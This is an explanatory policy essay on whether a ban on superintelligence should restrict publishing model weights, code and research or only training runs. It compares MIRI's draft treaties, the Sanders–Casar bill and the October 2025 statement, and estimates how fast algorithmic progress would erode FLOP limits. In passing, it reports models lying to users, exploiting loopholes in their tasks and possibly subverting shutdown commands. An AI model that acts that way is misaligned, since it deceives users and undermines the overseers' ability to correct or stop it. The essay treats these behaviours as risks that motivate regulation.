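# Should a Ban on Superintelligence Cover Publishing and Sharing AI Models and Tools, or Only Training Runs?

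## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and which acts are in dispute?

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would prohibit anyone from building an AI system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Proposals usually start by limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a new model, because training is expensive and hard to hide. A laboratory could obey that limit and still post online, for strangers to download, a model it already has, the code it used to train that model, and a paper on a method that reaches the same performance with a fraction of the computation. The dispute is over whether a ban should forbid any of these acts.

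People who want a ban to cover only training runs think the offence is the run that produces superintelligence, and that anything short of that should be free to share. Those who would extend the ban to publishing and sharing hold a laboratory that releases a model or tool at least partly responsible for what others could then do with it.

### Why some people want a ban, and others want none

The demand for a ban comes mostly from people who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the statement's backers. The signatories, more than 50,000 according to the Center for AI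 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for such a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, explain the reasoning in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that an automated process sets the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so engineers cannot directly give it a chosen goal or reliably predict how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. Developers already fail at easier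 versions of this problem, since their models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in the tasks they receive. Nobody could correct such a failure in a system able to overpower humanity.

To gauge the size of the risk, they rely on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These answers are guesses about something nobody has observed, and they probably measure worry better than probability. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Using material published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time could not yet escape human control but were improving at relevant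 skills, such as working autonomously.

Many people oppose any ban, whatever its scope. Some would have governments license and regulate advanced AI, or build up society's defences first. Others favour a joint international project, or want their own country to race ahead while slowing its rivals. Scher and colleagues think all of these inadequate, but they concede that their own plan would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez pushed for a pause on data centres, which is a different measure, some Republicans and industry allies regarded a federal moratorium as close to economic self-sabotage, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. People who hold that view will oppose all the scopes described below, though they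 will presumably object more to the wide ones.

### How developers make a model, and how people use it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The developer gives the network examples, and when it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later attempts slightly better. A training run is any computation that sets or changes weights in this way.

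The first and most demanding stage is pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without paying for the work that produced it.

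Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, those chips would take about ten years to train gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal gives an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

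A limit in FLOP appeals to people who draft bans because a run far above the limit needs so much hardware that inspectors have some hope of finding it. But FLOP is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, and they use FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Post-training is further training of an existing model, and it usually takes far less computation than the first stage. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a developer might reward a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Anyone who holds the weights can do this, not only the original developer.

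One variety, distillation, matters a good deal for the question of sharing. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student acquires similar abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it also works on models whose owners keep the weights private. It spreads abilities that another developer has already paid to create, but it cannot by itself push beyond the best existing systems, because it needs a teacher that is already strong.

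Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes computation but doesn't change the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues found that, over the year to early 2026, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computation during use. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. For longer tasks, developers wrap it in ordinary software, called scaffolding, that supplies a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. Scaffolding lets the model plan and carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, and the combination is called an AI agent. Writing scaffolding requires no training run, but it can greatly change what the same model weights can accomplish.

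### The acts that a law could name

A legislature could forbid any one of the following acts and leave the others alone.

| Act | What it means | In the laboratory's case |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Set the weights of a new model | Did so earlier, within the limit |
| Modify | Change an existing model by post-training, or extend it with scaffolding | Open to everyone who downloads the model |
| Possess | Hold a copy of the weights | The laboratory, and now every downloader |
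| Run | Operate the model | The laboratory, and any downloader with enough hardware |
| Offer as a service | Let others send requests while the weights stay on the provider's machines | Did not do this |
| Transfer | Give weights, code, methods or access to a particular recipient | Did not do this |
| Publish | Make weights, code or methods available to the public at large | Did this with the model, the code and the paper |

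Arms treaties forbid some of these acts and not others. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues quote, forbids states to use these weapons or transfer them to anyone, but it does not ban every test of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand over bombs, and also to help or encourage other states to make their own. A ban that only limited training runs would be nearly the reverse of the laser protocol, because it would forbid making a model but not handing it over.

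In practice, these acts overlap. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning, so a training limit would already cover someone who downloads a model and does a large enough amount of retraining, but not someone who only adds scaffolding. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill announced by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, addresses modification through its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that "can easily be modified" to show the forbidden capabilities.

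Online services are hard to classify. The provider keeps the weights, can monitor requests, and can refuse some of them or cut a customer off, which looks much safer than releasing the weights. But a customer who collects enough answers can train another model on them (distillation), so a service may pass on some of the model's ability even if the provider never shares the weights.

People who want a ban rarely dispute that it should cover both building and running a superintelligence. It would be odd to outlaw building one but let people run one that somebody else had built, and Sanders and Casar would ban both development and deployment. The harder dispute is over sharing models and tools that fall short of superintelligence.

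### Open weights, open-source code and published research

People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is unhelpful for legal purposes. An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights, but it may include nothing else. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that the weights capture what the model has learned, so a recipient can reuse or adapt the model without knowing how its developer made it.

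In an open-source release, the developer also provides the source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model. Specialists still disagree about which parts a developer must provide. For example, Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but it withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence, so Bengio and colleagues do not class the models as open source.

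Intermediate arrangements also exist, in which customers use a model only through an app, send it requests from their own programs, or even fine-tune it while the developer keeps the weights. A rule with only two categories, "open" and "closed", would miss these.

Research can be published without a model or code. A paper may describe a new network design or a better training procedure, which readers must implement and pay to run before they benefit. The laboratory's weights give strangers a working model today, and its training code lets them repeat the work if they can find the data and the chips. Its paper gives them only an idea, but one that could make every later training run cheaper, including runs small enough to stay under the legal limit. MIRI cites falling training costs of this kind as a reason a training limit would not suffice for long.

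### Three possible scopes

A **training-only ban** forbids certain training runs but lets a laboratory publish or transfer its models and tools. Strangers who obtain them must respect the same limit when they train their own models, and enforcement begins only if they exceed it.

A **ban with transfer** also forbids distributing or acquiring the forbidden systems themselves. The laboratory would not break this additional rule by posting its model, because that model is not a superintelligence. The rule matters only if the training limit fails and a forbidden system exists, for example because someone broke the limit or used post-training to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one. Sharing that system would then be a crime.

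A **ban with enabling material** also restricts publishing or transferring methods, weights and tools that are not themselves forbidden systems but materially help someone build one. Only a ban this broad could restrict what the laboratory posted that afternoon, and it might not treat every posting the same way. The model may be weaker than others that anyone can already download, and the code may be routine, while the paper may bring a forbidden system nearer than either, even though it contains no model. The ban's reach depends largely on how "materially" is defined. Without such a threshold, the rule would extend to compilers and linear algebra textbooks, which also help people build AI.

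The choice between the narrowest and the widest of these depends largely on how one regards the person who uses published work to start a training run. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, reads the 2025 statement as directed at any action with a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence. A paper on cheaper training will rarely meet that test in its ordinary sense, since somebody else has to read it, gather the chips and start the run. Defenders of a training-only ban can therefore argue for punishing only whoever starts the run. Opponents reply that this person may live in a country outside the agreement, or may need so little hardware that no inspector would notice, and that publication was then the last step the law had a real chance of preventing. Scher and colleagues share the opponents' view, and their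 draft would prohibit both certain research and its publication.

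## How far do the existing ban proposals reach?

Two draft treaties from people at MIRI give the most detail on what people could publish and share under a ban. The bill by Sanders and Casar and the October 2025 statement focus on building superintelligence, so whether they cover published papers or downloadable models depends on how one interprets a few words.

### Training and research under MIRI's draft agreement

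Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for a proposed coalition led by the United States and China. They define a superintelligence as any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI could do that, so most of the draft's rules apply to earlier steps. The coalition would assume that any developer who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence, whatever the developer claimed.

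The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what some existing models used, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, as a margin against future improvements in methods. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it beforehand, open the code and data to the coalition's technical body, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission.

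The approved list would already reduce the effect of publishing a more efficient training method. A law-abiding laboratory could use the method only in runs below 10²² FLOP until the technical body approved it. But a country outside the agreement, or a group working secretly in a member country, would ignore the list, which is one reason to restrict publication as well.

Article VIII covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, such as better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The coalition's Research Controls division would classify all such work as "Controlled" or "Banned". Governments would monitor Controlled research and let the division review it, and they would prevent Banned research.

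The rule against sharing applies only to the Banned class. Governments must not assist, encourage or share such work, and the draft lists publishing, teaching, funding, hosting and "providing controlled tools or chips" among the ways of doing so. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that each government would be responsible for its own part of a project that spread across borders. For example, a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

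The division's decisions would therefore matter more to a researcher than the text of the article. The head of the technical body could change the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. A project might move from the Controlled class to the Banned class before the researcher had finished the paper. Each country would set up a secure channel for people to report restricted results they found by accident.

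Each country would also set its own penalties. The notes to the draft suggest that governments could start with the publication and funding of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. To check for secret work, the coalition could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from forbidden ones.

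It is less clear how large an advance must be before the rule applies. The article restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. The article's wording would probably allow a laboratory to publish a method that saves a tenth of the computation, but the notes would not. This gap is awkward for MIRI because its case for restricting research rests partly on the steady accumulation of improvements, many of which are presumably small.

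The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities towards superintelligence. The technical body could also permit individual training runs, even ones above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

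### What the draft leaves open about weights and tools

Scher and colleagues put the full list of dangerous activities in Articles IV to IX, which regulate hardware transfers closely. A member country could normally sell AI chips to another member but would normally have to refuse a buyer outside the coalition. For chipmaking equipment, even a sale between members would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. But the articles contain no specific rule against publishing a model's weights or sharing them with someone else.

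The omission makes some sense for models trained after the agreement. A lawful new model would be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that Scher and colleagues expect to be safe with 2025 methods, so there would be less reason to restrict sharing it.

Older models are a bigger problem. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have already released the weights of many of these, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using them. They propose instead to cap any post-training run at 10²³ FLOP, to keep people from greatly improving the models.

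To make the cap work, the draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Otherwise a developer could download an old model, continue its original training for up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and call the result a new model. For gpt-oss-120B, the cap is about 2% of the computation OpenAI used to train it. The largest cluster the draft would allow outside monitored facilities has the computing power of sixteen H100 chips and would take about 73 days to perform 10²³ FLOP. Its owner would need permission for any run longer than about a week, because such a run would exceed 10²² FLOP.

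This arrangement has at least two weaknesses, both involving sharing. The cap applies to each post-training run, and the draft does not specify whether several runs on the same model add up. If they don't, one person could train a downloaded model up to the cap and post the result, and someone else could train it further. Negotiators could fix this by counting all the computation spent on a model since the agreement began, but inspectors would then have to trace the history of files that anyone can copy and rename.

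The other weakness is that no article specifically forbids a company from publishing the weights of a strong model it has kept private, such as one trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP before the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain why nobody can recall weights that are already public, but that reasoning does not apply to weights that only one company has. A ban meant to limit what others might build from strong models could close this gap fairly easily, since it would only have to require a few developers to continue keeping their weights private.

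A government might try to close this gap by treating the model as a "controlled tool", a term the draft does not define. Giving a strong coding model to a team known to be doing banned research would then break the rule. The clause would be harder to apply to a developer who posts the same model publicly, because that developer would not be helping any particular banned project.

Article VIII mostly leaves out scaffolding too, because it singles out training methods and scaffolding involves no training. But Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, and they want the technical body to watch for such gains. In their notes, they also count advances in the algorithms for running a model as progress that the ban should stop. A government that relied on the notes might therefore restrict a paper on scaffolding, while one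 that relied on the article's wording probably would not.

For online services, the notes suggest only that the coalition could, if necessary, stop non-member countries from renting AI chips in member states or sending requests to models there. This would do little about models whose weights are public, since a country that lost access could download one and run it on its own chips. It would limit access to the strong private models described above, as long as their owners kept them private.

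Scher and colleagues do regard the release of weights as a risk. They list common standards with China for open-weight models among the steps governments could take before any agreement, but they connect the standards with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also want AI companies to protect their projects better, so that terrorists or rogue states cannot obtain them. Both measures deal with the misuse of existing abilities rather than the creation of new ones, which the articles on training and research cover.

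### The broader draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A companion document, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares most of its text with the draft by Scher and colleagues. It sets the same limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 10²³ FLOP for post-training, also counts any training of an older model as post-training, and prohibits sharing banned research in nearly the same words. Its drafters present it as an illustration and say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

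The main difference lies in how much research the two drafts restrict:

- **Training methods.** The book's draft restricts any improvement to the methods for creating leading models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It does not require the improvement to be significant.
- **Training outside large data centres.** It restricts all methods for distributed training and all methods designed for consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues restrict distributed training only if it would allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and otherwise target methods designed to evade the limits.
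- **Other kinds of AI.** It restricts research into every AI paradigm other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues would do so only where the research materially advances towards superintelligence.

Under the book's wording, a student who found a slightly better way to fine-tune small models on a gaming computer would be doing restricted research. The student might still be allowed to publish, because the authorities might put the work in the Controlled class. But the student and many other people would have to find out before publishing.

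The book's draft also has no exemption for research on particular applications, although it allows special permission for training runs in areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Such an exemption would not cover a medical imaging researcher who discovered a much better way to train general models, because the discovery would advance general abilities. But it would help someone who built a diagnostic program without machine learning, or who designed a drug-discovery model to train on ordinary computers. The book's draft restricts both kinds of work, even if neither brings superintelligence closer.

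In other respects the book's draft is more permissive. If the international agency did not respond to a proposed run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, unless the agency had asked for more time. The draft also has no list of approved techniques. A laboratory could therefore use an unfamiliar method in a run of this size if the agency did not respond, whereas Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to check the method against their list and sign off.

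The two drafts also differ in who makes the final decision on restricted research. The book's draft creates a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, which would decide by majority vote which research to restrict. The United States could lose such a vote, and American researchers would then have to stop publishing work that their own government considered harmless. Under the veto that Scher and colleagues propose, either the United States or China could block a new restriction.

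The general obligation at the head of the book's draft treaty uses the verbs "develop" and "deploy" but not "transfer", which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both apply to the weapons themselves. A country that gave a finished superintelligence to another would presumably have already broken the treaty by building it, so the omission may make little practical difference. Still, the draft forbids the system and restricts the research behind it without making it a separate offence to pass the system on.

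### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, they had not yet released the full text, Axios noted. They introduced the bill on 23 September. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

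The sponsors' descriptions of the bill contain no FLOP limit. They define a banned system by what it can do, and that definition changed over those three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement included any system that equals or outperforms people at a wide range of tasks, any that "can easily be modified" to do so, and any that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published the same day by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban.

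The press release for the introduction, printed in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition. A system must exceed human performance, and do so across most domains, whereas the September 3 wording required it only to match human performance. A model that equals people at a wide range of office work could therefore fall under the earlier wording but not this one. The release keeps a separate category for systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, but it moves subverting shutdown commands to a list of capabilities whose removal a new federal department would supervise. It also omits the words about easy modification, but this does not prove that the sponsors dropped the idea, because a one-sentence definition in a press release may leave out part of a longer one in a statute.

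Those words could make an otherwise permitted model forbidden before anybody has modified it. Suppose a laboratory has a model somewhat short of superintelligence, and a few days of post-training would make it superintelligent. Under the early definition, the model would already count as a superintelligence, so the laboratory could not lawfully deploy it and arguably could not keep developing it.

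How easy a modification is depends partly on who can attempt it. A laboratory that keeps the weights can refuse to make the change or to let customers make it. Once it posts the weights, anyone with enough hardware can try, including people who remove safeguards for fun. So the phrase restricts open release more than other ways of offering the same model, even though it mentions neither weights nor publication.

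However, nobody can apply the phrase with much confidence. Scher and colleagues used limits in FLOP to avoid predicting a model's abilities. The sponsors' early wording requires an especially hard prediction, about what the model could do after changes that nobody has yet tried. The answer could also change after a release. If someone published a much better post-training method two years later, a model that had been hard to modify would become easy to modify. Its developer would have done nothing new, and thousands of people might already have copies.

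MIRI's cap on post-training addresses the same danger by forbidding the large retraining run that might make a downloaded model dangerous, while leaving the model itself lawful. The cap is a number people can check, but it would not cover a small modification with a large effect. The sponsors' phrase would cover that modification, but it would leave developers unsure whether their models are legal.

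The bill's reach also depends on whether "deploy" includes posting weights for download. If it does, a developer could not release a superintelligence or, under the early definition, a model close to one. If it means only operating a system or selling its use, the developer could post the weights, and the people who ran them would commit the offence. The broader meaning better suits the sponsors' purpose, since they plainly want to prevent others from having such a system. But the bill carries up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for organisations, so legislators would do well to settle the question in the definition and not leave it to prosecutors.

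The bill's temporary pause may affect models well short of superintelligence more than its permanent ban does. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. After that, the Los Angeles Times reports, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. If posting weights counts as deployment, developers would need this approval to publish them. The department could then let a company offer a model online but not publish its weights, without having to decide that the model was nearly a superintelligence.

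The department would also monitor leading systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists the same duties. A company can fully comply with an order to retrain or delete a model only if it has not published the weights, because it cannot change copies that others hold. The department would therefore have a practical reason to care about releases even where the bill does not mention them.

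The sponsors' summaries do not mention research papers or training code. A court might conceivably treat a paper as part of "development", or as an attempt to "circumvent" the ban if its author wrote it to help a foreign project, but either reading would be strained for ordinary research. Export controls come closer to a rule on transfer. Sanders and Casar want the United States to use them to prevent superintelligence from being developed abroad, but their summaries leave open whether the controls would cover only chips or also weights and technical knowledge.

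When he introduced the bill, Casar claimed in a release carried by Orlando Advocate that it would also immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Depending on how the bill defines that capacity, it could cover coding and research agents, which help build other models but are not superintelligent themselves. Of the restrictions the sponsors have described, this is the closest to a rule about tools.

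### Proposals that restrict only development, or only access

The October 2025 statement mentions only development, not publication or transfer. Signing it doesn't show whether someone wants to restrict sharing, because it is a short public appeal that doesn't specify where the legal boundary should lie. A supporter of MIRI's research restrictions and an open-source developer who wants to ban only the final training run could both comfortably sign it.

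The emphasis on training dates back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a treaty whose central provision was a worldwide cap on the computation used to train an AI system. MIRI's later drafts keep this kind of cap and add the restrictions on research.

MIRI's drafts forbid the creation of stronger models but have no specific rule about who may obtain the existing ones. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made nearly the reverse choice in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They would keep the weights of dangerous models away from rogue actors such as terrorists, but they did not propose a treaty ban on training. They expected the major powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed at dominance.

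The table sets out the four texts that call for a ban. The column for the bill follows the sponsors' descriptions and press reports.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Sanders and Casar | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or post-training above 10²³; approval needed above 10²² | Same limits, but 30 days of silence normally counts as approval | No development of superintelligence; temporary pause on advanced AI | No development of superintelligence |
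| Research | No publishing or other sharing of Banned research; covers major advances | Same rule on sharing; covers a much wider range of research | No express rule on publication | No rule |
| Weights | No specific rule on release; cap on retraining | Same | No deployment of superintelligence; federal approval before deployment of advanced systems | No rule |
| Tools | No "controlled tools" for Banned research | Same | Halt to AI able to develop new AI, according to Casar | No rule |
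| Exceptions | Research on particular applications; special permission for some training runs | Special permission for some training runs | None described | Ban ends with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

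## Would a limit on training runs hold if new methods were still published?

MIRI's argument for restricting research is that a model's abilities depend on both how much computation its developer uses and how good the developer's methods are. A training limit caps only the computation, and anyone can use a method once it is public. If researchers keep publishing better methods, developers who obey the limit will be able to train stronger models every year, until one of them trains a superintelligence.

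In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher (2025), who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, said that if governments banned only one of the two inputs, progress would continue through the other, often in ways that are hard to predict. In their paper, Scher and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Gradual improvement would force inspectors to watch smaller computing clusters, and a sudden discovery could do the same with little warning. Their example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also get an entirely different kind of AI to work that never needed much computation, and a limit in FLOP would hardly restrain it.

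Few people dispute that methods matter, but it is much less clear how fast they improve, whether a cap on computation would itself slow that improvement, and how much of it spreads through published papers.

### How quickly the limit would loosen

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴/rᵗ FLOP after t years. Under MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ is normally the most anyone may use, and runs below 10²² need no permission. The model drops from the upper limit to the lower one when rᵗ reaches 100, which happens after

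t = ln(100) / ln(r) years.

If r is 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, this takes about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need two years for such a run today. After 4.2 years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a week, and their owner would not have to tell anyone. The draft's list of approved techniques would not prevent this, because it doesn't apply to runs that small. The same 4.2 years applies to any hundredfold gap, so a 10²⁴ FLOP run could by then produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

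The value of r is far less certain than the formula. The 3× figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed language models released between 2012 and 2023. They started from an equation that predicts a model's error, L, from the number of its weights, N, and the amount of training data, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially over time, so that a later model is treated as larger, and as trained on more data, than it really was. The growth rates that best fit past models imply that the computation needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months.

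One of the study's contributors has since reviewed the evidence in an opinion essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and has little trust in any of the numbers. With newer data, the 95% confidence interval for the 3× estimate runs from 1.5× to 64×. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given time, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result in either direction, and the essayist concedes that the objection may be devastating. A second paper by Ho and others, from 2025, gives 6× by its main method and 10× or 20× by alternatives.

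MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that combines several tests. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them, to see how fast the requirement fell. The median line showed a 16× fall per year, and an average using his subjective weights gave about 60×. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

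Lines like these are based on very few models, so one unusual pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that pace lasted for a year, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

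Another reason not to use 60× in the formula is that these figures measure how little computation a developer needs to match an ability that some model already has, and distillation greatly reduces that amount. An Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using 3% of the computation. But if a ban stopped people from training stronger teachers, distillation would only spread existing abilities to smaller developers, without bringing new ones within the limit. The high estimates are therefore a better guide to how soon many people could have today's best models than to how soon somebody could build a superintelligence.

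The table shows what each estimate implies. The essayist's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Time at the ends of the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 4.2 years | 1.1 to 11.4 years |
| Ho and others (2025) | 6× | 2.6 years | 1.2 to 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI's essayist | 10× | 2.0 years | 1.2 to 6.6 years |
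| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 years | No range given |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20× | 1.5 years | 0.9 to 6.6 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 years | No range given |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Even if methods improved by only 2× a year, a fixed limit would loosen a hundredfold in under seven years. The trend has to slow at some point, though nobody knows when. If it continued at 3× a year for 20 years, it would give the absurd result that a single H100 could train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in less than a third of a second.

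### Would a cap on computation slow the methods too?

The calculation assumes that methods improve each year whatever happens to computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. They trained small models, swapped out modern components one at a time, and measured how much more computation each model then needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. When they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total came to about 76×. The work of Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

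To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They then extended the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing computation between a larger model and more data.

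At 2.1× a year, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take 6.2 years. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a run just small enough to avoid inspection would still benefit a great deal from published methods. They extrapolate a gain of 3,360× for runs almost exactly at MIRI's lower limit. They also conclude that larger developers have gained more, which someone might use to argue that a ban on large runs can safely leave publication alone. But the small runs in which they found modest gains used around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, at least a million times less than MIRI's lower limit.

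The study gives more support to a training-only ban in another respect. If most past gains came from applying a few ideas at larger scale, a cap on scale would prevent much of the future gain. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. As developers train larger versions of these models, the models' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2×, so by that measure there is no progress. A regulator cares about improvement over today's models at a fixed amount of computation, which could be much slower than any rate in the table.

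A cap would also make discoveries harder, because some methods look unimpressive until somebody tries them in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, MIRI's training limit would achieve part of what Scher and colleagues want its research ban to achieve.

It is unclear how far to rely on these results, because the experiments used so little computation that the researchers had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better training data or post-training. Epoch AI's essayist suspects that much of the real progress comes from data, since developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and artificially generated text. The essayist also notes that models improved over the previous year although training computation grew little, which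 is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale. So a training limit would probably slow the improvement of methods without stopping it, and a rule on publication that ignored data would fail to cover much of what it was meant to restrict.

### How much progress spreads through papers?

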